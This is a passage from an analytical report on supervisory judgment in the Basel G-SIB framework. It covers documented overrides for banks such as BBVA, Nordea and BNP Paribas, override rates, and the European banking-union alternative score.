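For the 2025 exercise, a higher buffer would apply from January 2027 and a lower one from January 2026. All three decisions must meet the same conditions as those in the second and fourth Basel principles. They must also draw on ancillary indicators, which are optional under the Basel standard.

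The power to lower a bucket is narrower than its Basel counterpart. An EU authority can use it only on the strength of the alternative score, which treats business between countries of the European banking union as domestic, and can move the bank down by only one bucket. Under the Basel standard, a home supervisor could seek a lower bucket because the bank had just sold a large trading business, but Article 131(10) does not give an EU authority that option. The article also seems to offer no way to remove a bank from the list when its score is above the cut-off, because a bank in bucket 1 has no lower bucket to move to.

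The EU power also goes further than the Basel principles because authorities use it "taking into account the Single Resolution Mechanism", the banking union's common system for dealing with failing banks. The EBA (2020) explained that this system had made the orderly winding up of cross-border groups much easier, and that the alternative score should reflect this progress. This could conflict with the third Basel principle, which gives no credit for a good resolution regime. The Commission partly acknowledges the possible conflict in its regulation, which requires an authority that lowers a bucket to take into account, where appropriate, any views or reservations that the Basel Committee has adopted.

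The article contains no such provision for the two stricter powers, and it does not require approval from the Committee or the FSB for any of the three. Legally, the decision belongs to the national authority responsible for the group. In a case like that of the 70 small banks, if the bank had its headquarters in the EU and the FSB accepted the host's proposal, the home authority would still have to use its own power under point (a), and the article provides only that it "may" do so. A home supervisor without a veto at the consultation stage could therefore still block the result at the end, though with some damage to its reputation.

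EU law also requires more explanation. In 2013, the directive required reasons only when an authority designated a bank below the cut-off. Since the 2019 amendment, authorities have had to give the European Systemic Risk Board full reasons for using or not using each of the three powers. The Basel standard has no equivalent requirement, so the EU notifications are one of the few places to look for an authority's reasons for leaving the formula's result unchanged.

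In the United Kingdom, Regulation 25 (*Re-allocation in exercise of sound supervisory judgement*, Better Regulation) allows the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank supervisor, to designate a bank that the formula leaves out or put one in a higher bucket than its score indicates. The regulation does not give it the power to move a bank to a lower bucket.

### The United States, Switzerland, Japan and China

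The American rule appears to work by formula alone. Under the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015), a large bank calculates a "method 1" score, which closely follows the Basel formula and has the same 130-point cut-off. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (March 2026) describes the rule in the same way and proposes five main changes. Neither account of how a bank becomes a G-SIB includes a step for supervisory judgment, and none of the five changes would add one.

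At the time of the 2015 rule, a power to designate banks below the cut-off would have had little use in the United States. The Federal Reserve found that the eighth-highest American score was 146 and the ninth-highest was 51, which was 79 points below the cut-off. To add the ninth bank, a supervisor would have had to argue that the formula had scored it 79 points too low. The Federal Reserve also noted that banks scoring 51 or less were much closer in size and complexity to firms that authorities had already wound up in an orderly way than to the eight largest banks.

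American G-SIBs also calculate a second score, method 2, which replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding. They must meet the larger of the two resulting buffers. Under the Basel standard, supervisors now use the wholesale funding ratio only as an aid to judgment, whereas the American rule counts short-term wholesale funding automatically.

Method 2 could make an upward override irrelevant. Suppose an American bank has a buffer of 1.5% under method 1 and 3.0% under method 2. If the FSB moved it from bucket 2 to bucket 3, the international minimum would rise to 2.0%, which the bank would already exceed. The Federal Reserve also has broad statutory authority over banks' capital, so it might still be able to ask for more even though this rule has no override.

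The Basel Committee's *Systemically important banks* (2016) announced reviews of the rules in the five jurisdictions that were then home to G-SIBs: China, the EU, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. The Committee's report on the United States, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2016), graded the American rules "compliant", the highest of four grades. The Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents the heads of the eight largest American banks, quotes a passage from the report in which the Committee called parts of the American framework more conservative than its own and cited the alternative calculation, which generally leads to higher requirements.

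Switzerland and Japan received the same grade in Basel Committee reports of the same date. These grades do not show that either country adopted the power. The Committee wrote that supervisory judgment "can" be part of the process, which suggests it is optional, and gave the top grade to an American rule that seems to have no such step. China's inclusion in the 2016 reviews does not show that it adopted the power either. A country may also not need a separate power if its law applies the buckets on the FSB's list, because the list would already reflect any override. Where the law requires the buffer to be calculated from the bank's score, as in the United States, the national regulator would need another legal basis for an override.

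## Documented overrides since 2011, apart from the banking-union case

Supervisors seem to have overridden the formula for four or five banks since 2011. They added two banks that the formula had left out of the first list, later added the Spanish bank BBVA, and probably kept the Nordic bank Nordea on the list for several years despite its low score. The French supervisor also lowered BNP Paribas's bucket and openly declared the override. The evidence for the earlier cases is less direct and comes from a central bank's article, a note by BBVA's own research department and a comparison of Nordea's scores with the published lists.

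### How to detect an override

The Basel Committee explains on its data page that supervisors can use judgment to put a bank in a higher or lower bucket than its score implies. The page includes a dashboard of scores since 2014, so an outsider can check for overrides by comparing the bucket each score implies with the bucket on the FSB's list.

The November 2014 list used balance sheets from the end of 2013, so pairing it with scores from the end of 2014 produces false mismatches. Scores also have to be compared with the FSB's bucket, not with the capital a bank has to hold, which may be higher.

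The table applies the test to six banks. The scores for Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) come from an article by the data vendor ClarusFT, *Want to know all about Global Systemic Banks?*. Nordea's scores come from a Risk.net article, *What's Finnish for 'too big to fail'?* (2018), and the French banks' scores come from the ACPR's form for the end of 2024.

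| List | Bank | Score | Result under the formula | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | RBS | 238 | Bucket 2 | Bucket 2 |
| 2014 | ICBC | 181 | Bucket 1 | Bucket 1 |
| 2014–2017 | Nordea | Below 130 each year | Not a G-SIB | G-SIB |
| 2018 | Nordea | 118 | Not a G-SIB | Not a G-SIB |
| 2025 | Groupe Crédit Agricole | 257 | Bucket 2 | Bucket 2 |
| 2025 | Société Générale | 202 | Bucket 1 | Bucket 1 |
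| 2025 | Groupe BPCE | 151 | Bucket 1 | Bucket 1 |

A mismatch is strong evidence of an override but not proof, because banks may correct their figures after publishing them. Such corrections have typically been too small to change a bank's bucket, so they are unlikely to explain a large or repeated mismatch.

The test could also miss an override. The Basel Committee (2014) described judgment as an adjustment to the score, after which the adjusted score determines the bucket. If a published score already included the adjustment, it would match the bucket. The safest check is to recalculate the score from the bank's disclosed figures, because the adjustment does not alter those. The Committee warned in the same statement that, because supervisors could use judgment, disclosed data might not always be consistent with the final buckets.

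None of this works for the first three lists. The FSB promised in November 2011 to make the method and data public so that markets and institutions could replicate the authorities' decisions. But the Basel Committee planned to release the sample totals and the cut-off only by November 2014. For 2011 to 2013, outsiders have to rely on what officials and banks chose to reveal.

### Two unnamed banks on the first list

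In July 2011, the Basel Committee had trial scores for 73 banks, based on data from the end of 2009. It set a tentative cut-off between the 27th and 28th banks because of how the scores clustered. A home supervisor had used its judgment to add one more bank, so the Committee expected 28 G-SIBs.

The FSB's first list, published four months later, had 29 banks. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Global Systemically Important Banks* (2012), 27 of them qualified by score and two, or about 7% of the list, were added on their home supervisor's judgment. In July, 27 banks had also qualified by score, but only one had been added.

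The Reserve Bank printed all 29 names without marking the two additions or giving reasons for them. It also did not make clear whether one supervisor added both banks or two supervisors added one each. Commerzbank, Dexia and Lloyds are possible candidates because they left the list in 2012. However, the FSB based the 2012 list on data from the end of 2011, so a bank could have qualified by score on the 2009 figures and dropped out on the newer ones. Nordea is another candidate because of its later scores, but nobody outside the process knows its 2011 score.

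These first additions required little of the banks at first. The G-SIBs of 2011 had to prepare recovery and resolution plans by the end of 2012, but the capital buffers were to start only in 2016, for banks on the 2014 list. This delay probably made it easier for supervisors to propose additions and for the Committee to accept them.

Supervisors also used a weaker form of discretion in 2011, when they chose the 73 banks for the sample partly by size and partly by judgment. National supervisors can still add banks to the sample, but an added bank becomes a G-SIB under the formula only if its score reaches the cut-off.

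Adding a bank to the sample can also lower other banks' scores, because it enlarges the sample totals. Suppose supervisors add a bank with exposures of €500 billion, about 0.45% of the sample total at the end of 2024, and a similar share of every other indicator. A bank that would otherwise have scored 330 would then score about 328.5, which rounds to 329 and puts it in bucket 2 instead of bucket 3. Only a bank already at a bucket boundary would move this way, and the move would not reflect any judgment about that bank's importance.

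### BBVA, 2012 to 2014

BBVA was not on the first list but joined it in 2012 and left in November 2015. That month, Fraile, Ivanov and Pacheco (2015), three of the bank's own analysts, wrote in *2015 G-SIBs list* that BBVA had been on the list from 2012 to 2014 "due to supervisory judgement" and that its exit had the same cause.

The second half of that statement seems to conflict with the same note's rule that supervisors cannot take a bank off the list if its score is above the cut-off. Both can be true if BBVA scored below 130 throughout. In that case, a supervisor overrode the formula in each of the three years to keep the bank on the list, and the formula's result applied again in 2015 without an override.

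The note gives no score for BBVA and does not name the authority that made the proposal or explain why it was made. BBVA also had some incentive to tell investors that it had never been systemically important under the formula. Still, a bank is well placed to know why it is on the list, and the timing supports BBVA's account. Its exit was one of three changes in 2015, and the FSB attributed that year's changes partly to supervisory judgment, according to PwC's *FSB 2015 update of list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs)*.

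The capital at stake was small here too. The 2012 and 2013 lists never led to a buffer. The 2014 list did, but the Committee phased the buffers in, so banks had to meet only a quarter of the requirement at the start of 2016. For a bank in bucket 1, that was 0.25% of risk-weighted assets.

### Nordea, 2014 to 2017

Nordea was on every list from 2011 to 2017. The Risk.net article reported in 2018 that the bank had scored below 130 in every exercise since 2014, the first year for which outsiders could recalculate the scores. Nordea left the list in 2018 with a score of 118, after cutting its exposures and payments activity in 2017.

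The article suggested that Nordea's final data might have differed from what it had published, or that its supervisor might have judged the bank more important than its score implied. Risk.net asked the Basel Committee, which did not respond.

An override is a much more likely explanation than data corrections, which would have had to lift Nordea over the cut-off four years in a row and then stop. According to the article, Nordea's score also barely changed from year to year, yet the bank was a G-SIB in 2017 and not in 2018. If the score had determined its status, that status should have stayed the same.

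Nordea's supervisor changed in 2018, when the bank moved its headquarters from Sweden to Finland and responsibility passed from the Swedish authority, Finansinspektionen, to the European Central Bank. Risk.net suggested that the new supervisor might have taken a different view. That fits the procedure, because the Committee starts from the score every year and an override ends unless an authority makes the case for it again. A new home supervisor that did not share its predecessor's opinion could therefore let the override end by not making that case.

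A document that would settle the question may exist, because the EU regulation on EUR-Lex requires authorities to explain such designations to the EBA. If Sweden designated Nordea this way after that requirement took effect, it should have submitted an explanation. Risk.net complained that the public had seen no explanation and argued that supervisors who use judgment should explain it.

### Groupe BPCE, 2017 and 2018

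BPCE may be another case because it left the list for only one year. GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks* reported its removal in 2017 as one of seven changes to that year's list. BBVA Research (2018) recorded its return a year later and noted that it had been a G-SIB from 2011 until its removal.

European law makes it very unlikely that the French supervisor took BPCE off the list against the formula. The directive's original text, in *Prudential Supervision*, still applied in 2017 and allowed only the two stricter kinds of override. If BPCE had scored at or above the cut-off of 130 that year, France would have had to treat it as a G-SII, so its score had almost certainly fallen below the cut-off. Judgment could have played a part only if, as with BBVA, an earlier judgment had kept the bank on the list and a supervisor then withdrew that judgment.

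BPCE's return to the G-SIB list in 2018 could have been an override under the same law, but a small rise in its score would explain it equally well. BPCE is still one of the lower-scoring G-SIBs, and a bank close to the cut-off can leave and rejoin the list because its score moves by a single point.

BPCE's short absence from the FSB's list could have left it without a G-SIB buffer from January 2018 until January 2020, because lower buffers normally take effect sooner than higher ones. To prevent this, France could postpone the reduction or use its judgment to keep BPCE designated under European law even though the FSB had dropped it. It is unclear whether France did either, and the record below excludes BPCE.

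### The record and the rate

The table brings the cases together, including the two years in which the French supervisor declared its override for BNP Paribas.

| Year of list | Bank | Direction | Score | Proposing authority | Stated reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Two unnamed banks | Added | Below the first cut-off | Home supervisor or supervisors | None published | Reserve Bank of Australia |
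| 2012, 2013, 2014 | BBVA | Added | Not stated, presumably below the cut-off | Not named | None given | The bank's own analysts |
| 2014, 2015, 2016, 2017 | Nordea | Probably kept on the list | Below 130 | Presumably Finansinspektionen | None given | Scores compared with the lists |
| 2023 | BNP Paribas | Lowered by one bucket | Above the range of its bucket | ACPR | Alternative score | The supervisor's notification |
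| 2025 | BNP Paribas | Lowered by one bucket | Above the range of its bucket | ACPR | Alternative score | The supervisor's notification |

The best unit for measuring the override rate is the bank-year (one bank in one annual exercise), because an override must be renewed each year. BBVA therefore counts three times and Nordea four. The total is nine additions, no increases and two decreases.

Additions need a different denominator from changes of bucket. Supervisors can add only a bank that scores below the cut-off, and they can change the bucket only of a bank that scores above it. The lists from 2011 to 2026 contain about 471 bank-years:

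```
2011–2013:  29 + 28 + 29 =  86
2014–2017:  4 × 30       = 120
2018:                       29
2019–2022:  4 × 30       = 120
2023–2026:  4 × 29       = 116
total                    = 471

above the cut-off:  471 − 9 additions = 462
whole sample:       16 × 75           = 1,200 (approximately)
below the cut-off:  1,200 − 462       = 738 (approximately)
```

The sum assumes 30 banks in 2016, 2020 and 2021, as in the years on either side. The 2011 sample had slightly fewer than 75 banks. Later samples could have more than 75 because they also include G-SIBs outside the top 75 and banks that supervisors add.

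| Type of override | Number | Bank-years in which it was possible | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition below the cut-off | 9 | 738 | 1.2% |
| Increase to a higher bucket | 0 | 462 | 0% |
| Decrease to a lower bucket | 2 | 462 | 0.4% |
| All overrides | 11 | 1,200 | 0.9% |

The total rate is about one override per 109 bank-years. It falls to four in 1,200 bank-years, or 0.3%, if only officially confirmed cases are counted, namely the two additions of 2011 and the two BNP Paribas decisions.

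Among banks that scored just under the cut-off of 130, additions must have been considerably more common than 1.2%. That rate covers all the banks below the cut-off, and most of them are far below it, like the American bank that scored 51 in the Federal Reserve's comparison. No supervisor would consider adding those banks.

All nine documented additions were to the lists of 2011 to 2017, and the only documented overrides since then lowered a requirement. If the accounts of BBVA and Nordea are both right, two of the 30 banks on the 2014 list were there by judgment, the same number as in 2011. The documented additions stop at about the time the buffers reached their full size. That may be a coincidence, since there are so few cases and Nordea changed supervisors at about the same time.

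### Gaps in the public record

The FSB has acknowledged using supervisory judgment but has not published a count of those uses in its annual statements. The FSB (2014) attributed that year's changes to better data, changes in banks' activity and "the use of supervisory judgement", without saying which bank each cause applied to. The 2015 statement used the same wording. According to Portfolio.hu, in 2026 the FSB attributed changes in scores mostly to banks' activity.

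The 2014 statement may point to an override that is missing from the table. *2014 G-SIFIS list* (Alonso, Abascal and colleagues, 2014) reports three changes that year. Agricultural Bank of China joined the list, and UBS and Crédit Agricole moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. BBVA and Nordea stayed where they were, so on a strict reading judgment must have affected at least one of the other three banks. But the FSB may have used a stock phrase to cover the whole list, and the statement is too vague to justify another row.

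The lists of 2012 and 2013 are probably the weakest part of the record. If Nordea was already below the cut-off then, or if either of the two unnamed banks stayed on the list by judgment after 2011, the table undercounts additions. It counts only BBVA for those years because BBVA is the only bank whose analysts said why it was on the list.

A larger gap is that the public record leaves out proposals that the Basel Committee rejected and those that supervisors withdrew or never submitted. The eleven successes could have come from eleven proposals, all accepted, or equally from 44 proposals, a quarter of them accepted. In the second case, supervisors would have tried to use the power in nearly 4% of bank-years. The first case would suggest that supervisors seldom disagree with the formula strongly enough to act, and the second that they disagree more often but usually fail to convince their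 colleagues.

Without the missing proposals, it is also hard to tell why there have been no increases. Perhaps no supervisor wanted to move a listed bank to a higher bucket, or foreign authorities tried and failed to meet the higher standard of proof that applies to them. A home supervisor may instead have demanded more capital under national law, which would not change the bank's bucket on the FSB's list.

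## The BNP Paribas override and the banking-union score

The French overrides for BNP Paribas are the only ones on record for which a supervisor published both the decision and the alternative score behind it. This second score, for banks in the European banking union, treats part of their business in other member countries as domestic. BNP Paribas is therefore the best-documented case, but it is unusual because a supervisor who relies on this score does not need to survey customers or analyse payment records.

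### Why the banking union wanted a different count

The banking union is a group of European countries that have handed much of their bank supervision to common institutions. The rating agency Fitch described it in a 2022 analysis, reproduced in Finadium's *Fitch*, as the 19 countries that then used the euro plus Bulgaria and Croatia. The plan for the union has three parts:

1. The European Central Bank leads a common system of supervision.
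2. A Single Resolution Board, with its own fund, deals with failing banks.
3. A common insurance scheme would protect deposits in every member country.

The third part of the banking union, common deposit insurance, does not exist. In its 2026 report on bank competitiveness, the European Commission still called the union incomplete and noted no recent progress on it, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Unveils Reform Agenda For EU Bank Competitiveness*.

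The ordinary Basel formula does not take the European banking union into account. A French bank's loan to a company in Belgium adds to the bank's cross-jurisdictional score, while a New York bank's loan to a company in California does not. This raises the score of BNP Paribas, which has long-established businesses in Italy, Belgium and Luxembourg as well as France.

The category exists because authorities in many countries have to coordinate when they wind up an international bank. Inside the banking union, one board now leads this work for the largest banks, so business in another member country should require less of this coordination than business in Brazil or Japan. The EBA made a similar argument in 2020, when it explained why European law had introduced a second score.

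The comparison with the United States is imperfect, however. Depositors in each member country still depend on a national guarantee scheme, and a bank's subsidiaries often have to meet their own capital and liquidity requirements. Fitch pointed to the resulting limits on moving capital and funding within a group. If a parent bank in Paris cannot freely use its Belgian subsidiary's spare cash, the two are less like branches of one domestic bank than the argument for the union suggests.

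### The 2022 review and the alternative score

The Basel Committee accepted part of the European argument in 2022. According to Fitch, it completed a special review of its method and agreed to treat two-thirds of exposures within the banking union as domestic. This change affects only the cross-jurisdictional category.

The calculation is easiest to see with round numbers. A French bank has €300 billion of claims abroad, of which €120 billion are in other banking-union countries. Two-thirds of that €120 billion, or €80 billion, becomes domestic, so the alternative score counts €220 billion of foreign claims. Liabilities work the same way:

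```
foreign amount in the alternative score
    = foreign amount − 2/3 × part within the banking union
```

Fitch thought the lack of common deposit insurance was probably why the Committee stopped at two-thirds. A common scheme would spread the cost of a local shock over the whole union, making a failure less dangerous for any one country. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show why the Committee chose two-thirds rather than a half or three-quarters. The figure also looks like a compromise between members who wanted full recognition and members who wanted none.

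The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the Committee's third principle, under which the quality of a country's resolution regime cannot justify an override. Supporters of the agreement could answer that the alternative score reflects the number of separate authorities involved, whatever their quality. The Committee used the same distinction in 2011 to defend the number of jurisdictions as an ancillary indicator. But if the missing deposit insurance explains the one-third that the Committee withheld, the quality of the union's arrangements did affect the result.

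The ordinary formula did not change. According to the Risk.net article *Eurozone G-Sib waiver cuts BNP Paribas a break*, the Committee and the European Central Bank introduced a complementary score for banks in the banking union. A bank keeps its ordinary score, but its supervisor can use the complementary score as grounds for moving it to a lower bucket. European law already provided for this in Article 131(10).

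Using supervisory judgment in this way had a practical advantage: it lowered the score without changing the scores of banks outside the union. If the Committee had instead removed some of the union's internal business from the sample totals, banks elsewhere, such as in New York, London or Tokyo, would have had a larger share of cross-jurisdictional activity and so a higher score, without doing any new business.

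Those banks still have a reason to object to the result. A competitor with the same ordinary score as BNP Paribas, but with its foreign business outside the banking union, would have to hold a higher buffer. Even BNP Paribas gets no discount on its business in Poland or the United States, because neither country belongs to the banking union.

### The 2025 decision

In the 2025 exercise, BNP Paribas had an ordinary score of 344, which corresponds to bucket 3 and a buffer of 2.0%. Its alternative score of 311 fell in bucket 2. The ACPR set the buffer at 1.5% and marked the figure "supervisory judgment" on its notification form.

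The form also shows where the 344 came from. The bank scored 247 for size, 231 for substitutability, 398 for complexity, 280 for interconnectedness and 564 for cross-border activity, and 344 is the average of the five. Without cross-border activity, the average is 289.

The form has no category scores for the alternative method, but the size of the adjustment can be calculated from the overall scores. Each category counts for a fifth of the overall score, so a difference of 33 points overall implies that the cross-border score, the only one that changes, falls by about 165 points, from 564 to about 399. The same calculation works for the other French banks on the form, although rounding makes each implied cut uncertain by up to about five points.

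| Bank, 2025 | Ordinary score | Alternative score | Difference | Cross-border score | Implied cut | Cut as share of cross-border score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | 344 | 311 | 33 | 564 | 165 | 29% |
| Groupe Crédit Agricole | 257 | 246 | 11 | 280 | 55 | 20% |
| Société Générale | 202 | 196 | 6 | 254 | 30 | 12% |
| Groupe BPCE | 151 | 147 | 4 | 117 | 20 | 17% |

BNP Paribas gains most because it has the most foreign business and much of that business is inside the banking union. If the 165-point cut is two-thirds of the points from business within the union, that business accounts for about 248 points, or 44% of the bank's cross-border score. *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas' cross-border G-Sib activity* (Mok, 2026) puts the effect above the 29% in the table. The difference could come from newer data, or from counting all business within the union instead of two-thirds.

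All four banks have a lower alternative score, but only BNP Paribas changes bucket, because only its two scores fall on either side of a bucket boundary. Crédit Agricole is in bucket 2 on both scores, and Société Générale and BPCE are in bucket 1 on both.

The ACPR explained in one sentence that the bank's "ASTRA score" was "significantly below the threshold of bucket 3" and fully justified the adjustment. The form does not define "ASTRA score", but it must mean the alternative score, since only that one of the bank's two overall scores is below 330. The ACPR cited no ancillary indicators and did not describe what would happen if the bank failed. It may have told the EBA more, because European rules require written reasons and the use of ancillary indicators.

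The dates suggest that the decision was never in much doubt. The form gives 1 October 2025 as the notification date, one day before the Basel Committee approved that year's results, and already includes the statement that the ACPR "will use" its judgment. The formal decision followed on 16 October and publication on 2 December.

### What half a point is worth

The override spared BNP Paribas half a percentage point of its risk-weighted assets. The bank's published ratios make it possible to estimate the amount in euros. BNP Paribas (2026) reported that at the end of September 2026 its Tier 1 capital, which consists of Common Equity Tier 1 and some loss-absorbing bonds, came to 15.59% of risk-weighted assets. The same capital came to 4.44% of its leverage exposure, a total in which safe and risky assets count equally. Risk-weighted assets must therefore be about 28.5% of that exposure. The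 size score gives a rough figure for the exposure itself:

```
exposure             ≈ 2.47% × €112,282 billion         ≈ €2,773 billion
risk-weighted assets ≈ (4.44 / 15.59) × €2,773 billion  ≈ €790 billion
half a point         ≈ 0.5% × €790 billion              ≈ €4 billion
```

The estimate could easily be off by a few hundred million euros, because it combines ratios from 2026 with exposures from the end of 2024, and the exposure measure behind the size score includes insurance subsidiaries in full. Four billion euros is about 4% of the bank's Common Equity Tier 1 capital, which stood at 12.91% of risk-weighted assets.

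The override kept the bank's buffer at 1.5% by preventing an increase that would have started in January 2027. It did not release €4 billion that the bank was already holding for this purpose. The increase would not have forced the bank to raise money in a hurry. Fitch noted in 2022 that the G-SIB buffer was not a constraint for euro-area banks at the time, and that a lower one mainly gave them more freedom in managing their capital.

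A later French decision reduced the override's value. France also sets a domestic buffer for the bank, which has to meet only the higher of the two buffers. When the ACPR made its decision in October 2025, both were 1.5%. The domestic buffer will rise to 1.75% in January 2027, and the bank will have to hold that much despite the override. This cuts the saving for 2027 from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points, or from about €4 billion to about €2 billion.

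### Five years of decisions

The alternative score has been in use since the 2022 exercise, and BNP Paribas was in bucket 2 on the first four lists.

| List | Ordinary score | Alternative score | Bucket | Buffer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Not in the bank's announcement | Not in the bank's announcement | 2 | 1.5% | Alternative score, according to Risk.net |
| 2023 | 336 | 300 | 2 | 1.5% | Override declared by the ACPR |
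| 2024 | Not in the bank's announcement | Not in the bank's announcement | 2 | 1.5% | Not stated |
| 2025 | 344 | 311 | 2 | 1.5% | Override declared by the ACPR |
| 2026 | Not in the bank's announcement | Not in the bank's announcement | 3 | 2.0% from 2028 | Not stated |

Fitch had predicted that the review would help BNP Paribas more than any other bank and could move it from bucket 3 to bucket 2, although it expected a change in the treatment of insurance subsidiaries to offset part of the benefit. BNP Paribas (2022) announced in November that it was in bucket 2 and that its buffer would remain at 1.5% from January 2023. The word "remain" makes sense if the bank had moved up to bucket 3 on the 2021 list, because the higher buffer would have started in January 2023 and the 2022 decision cancelled it before it took effect.

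The bank's announcement did not mention judgment and described bucket 2 as "corresponding to its score", but the Risk.net article on the first year attributed the lower surcharge to the new treatment of the banking union. Risk.net's account is more convincing because it explains why the bank's bucket fell in the same year the second score was introduced.

In 2023, the ordinary score was 336, six points above the bottom of bucket 3, and the alternative score was 300. The ACPR declared an override and explained it with a sentence that it reused two years later. According to *EU exposures carve-out cuts BNPP's G-Sib surcharge once more*, another Risk.net article, BNP Paribas was the only one of 17 EU banks in the exercise to benefit, as it had been the year before.

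In 2024, BNP Paribas again announced bucket 2 with a buffer of 1.5%, in almost the same words as in 2022 (BNP Paribas 2024). The wording doesn't show whether the ACPR used its judgment, since the bank also used it in 2022, when the ACPR apparently did. An override is likely, because the ordinary score was above 330 in the years before and after. But a score of 336 needs to fall by only seven points to reach bucket 2 without an override, and that can happen in a single year.

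The earlier tally of two decreases included only the decisions that the ACPR declared. Adding 2022 makes three, and 2024 may be a fourth. Three decreases would be 0.6% of the bank-years in which one was possible, and four would be 0.9%, compared with 0.4% for two. All of them would still involve the same bank and have the same reason.

### Why BPCE stayed on the list

Groupe BPCE also had scores on either side of the 130 cut-off in 2023, with an ordinary score of 132 and an alternative score of 129. If the alternative score had determined its status, BPCE would no longer have been a G-SIB. But the ACPR's form shows the bank in bucket 1 under both methods.

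The Basel Committee said in 2022 that no bank would drop out of the list as a result of the review. Fitch concluded that some banks in the lowest bucket would stay there despite reduced scores, and named BPCE, UniCredit and ING as banks that might otherwise fall below the cut-off. European law has the same effect, because it uses the ordinary score to decide whether a bank is a G-SII and allows the alternative score only to move a G-SII down by a bucket.

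The form's entry for BPCE is therefore slightly misleading, because a score of 129 falls below bucket 1, which starts at 130. It would be more accurate to say that the alternative score has no effect for BPCE.

*BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that UniCredit left the list in 2023. Given the Committee's promise, UniCredit's ordinary score must have fallen below the cut-off, unless an earlier override had been keeping it on the list.

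This difference between boundaries is hard to defend on the merits. If the alternative score measures the effect of a failure better than the ordinary score, it should do so at 130 as well as at 330. If it is too uncertain to remove BPCE from the list, why it is reliable enough to cut a much larger bank's buffer by half a percentage point is not obvious. The likely explanation is caution, since leaving the list also frees a bank from the total loss-absorbing capacity standard and the other international requirements for G-SIBs, while moving down a bucket only reduces its buffer.

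An exit would not have changed BPCE's buffer requirement at the time, because its domestic buffer was 1.0%, the same as its G-SII buffer.

### The move to bucket 3

The run of lower buckets ended in November 2026, when BNP Paribas announced that it was in bucket 3 based on its end-2025 figures, with a buffer of 2.0% from 1 January 2028. Neither the bank nor Gandel's report for Reuters gave a reason or mentioned the alternative score. There are three possible explanations.

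The alternative score may have reached 330. That would have required a rise of 19 points from 311 in one year, compared with 11 points over the two years from 2023 to 2025. An increase of about 6% in the bank's share of every category would have been enough. Growth in size alone is not a plausible explanation, because it would have taken more than €1 trillion of additional exposures.

Exchange rates could produce a rise like that without any growth at the bank. When the dollar weakens, the amounts American banks report are worth less in euros, so the sample totals fall and banks with mostly European business have larger shares. If half of the sample's amounts were in dollars, a 12% fall in the dollar would reduce the totals by 6%. BNP Paribas also has business in dollars, so its figures would shrink a little too, and growth at other banks would offset part of the effect. Some evidence suggests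 that currencies mattered in the 2026 exercise. Risk.net linked a reshuffle among the largest derivatives dealers to a weaker dollar and reported that American banks' scores for size and substitutability had fallen.

Alternatively, the score may have stayed below 330 without being "significantly" below it. The ACPR used that word in both of its declared overrides, when the alternative score was 30 and then 19 points below the boundary. If the score had been 327, the ACPR could not honestly have used the word again. It has never stated how large the gap must be to count as significant.

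The ACPR may also have decided that an override was no longer worthwhile. BNP Paribas's domestic buffer will rise to 2.0% on 1 January 2028, the same day its G-SIB buffer rises. Keeping the bank in bucket 2 would not have lowered the capital it must hold as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, because the domestic buffer would have required 2.0% anyway.

An override would still have affected the bank's leverage requirement, which sets a minimum ratio of Tier 1 capital to leverage exposure. BNP Paribas expects its minimum to rise from 3.85% to 4.10% in January 2028 if it stays in bucket 3 on the 2027 list and another part of the requirement does not change. The domestic buffer does not seem to have this effect, because the bank expects no change in its leverage requirement when that buffer increases in January 2027. On exposures of €2.8 trillion, the higher minimum would require about €7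 billion more Tier 1 capital. The bank's leverage ratio of 4.44% would still exceed the new minimum, but its margin would shrink from 0.59 to 0.34 of a percentage point.

The bank therefore still had a reason to want an override, which weakens the third explanation. The first seems the most likely, since a general shift in exchange rates could have moved the alternative score far enough. The ACPR's notification for 2026 should show which explanation is right, because the form has a column for the alternative score and, under European law, the ACPR must give reasons whether or not it uses the power.

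The higher buffer could also never take effect. If the bank is back in bucket 2 on the November 2027 list, the reduction would normally apply from January 2028, when the increase is due. Something similar seems to have happened in 2022. The domestic buffer would keep the risk-weighted requirement at 2.0%, but the leverage requirement would stay lower.

### The consultation of October 2026

A wider review now covers the future of the alternative score. In March 2026, the Basel Committee's oversight body endorsed a targeted review of the governance and transparency of the G-SIB method (Bank for International Settlements, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). The Committee opened its consultation on the method on 16 October. In early November, Mok reported that the consultation could cement the preferential treatment of European banks.

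The measures against window dressing that the Committee published with the consultation were final amendments, not proposals for comment. According to Walker, raising the reporting threshold for banks outside the sample would cut that group by 60%. That would remove 24 banks, so the group must now number about 40. None of these banks is close to becoming a G-SIB, but outsiders would have less information to check whether supervisors had left an unusual bank out of the sample.

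"Cement" could mean two different things for the banking union. First, the Committee could keep the alternative score as grounds for an override and describe the procedure more precisely in the standard. The ordinary score would stay the same, and the national supervisor would still decide each year whether to override it. This would suit a review of transparency, especially if the Committee required supervisors to publish both scores and explain any decision not to follow the lower one.

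The other option is to put the discount into the formula. BNP Paribas would then have scored 311 in 2025 and entered bucket 2 without a supervisory decision. Its buffer would have been the same, but the record would no longer show an override. The Committee would also have to decide whether its 2022 promise still applied, because without it, a bank in BPCE's 2023 position would leave the list with a score of 129.

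A change to the formula would probably affect banks outside the union too. The implied cuts for the four French banks in 2025 add up to 270 points, or 2.7% of the sample's cross-border activity. If the Committee subtracted that amount from the totals, the cross-border scores of all other banks would rise by about 2.8%. A bank outside the union with a cross-border score of 600 would gain about 17 points in that category and about 3 overall. If its overall score had been 327, that would be enough to move it into bucket 3. Discounts for German, Dutch, Italian and Spanish banks would increase the effect. The Committee could avoid this by leaving the totals unchanged, but then the banks' shares would no longer add up to 100%.

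### Is it still judgment?

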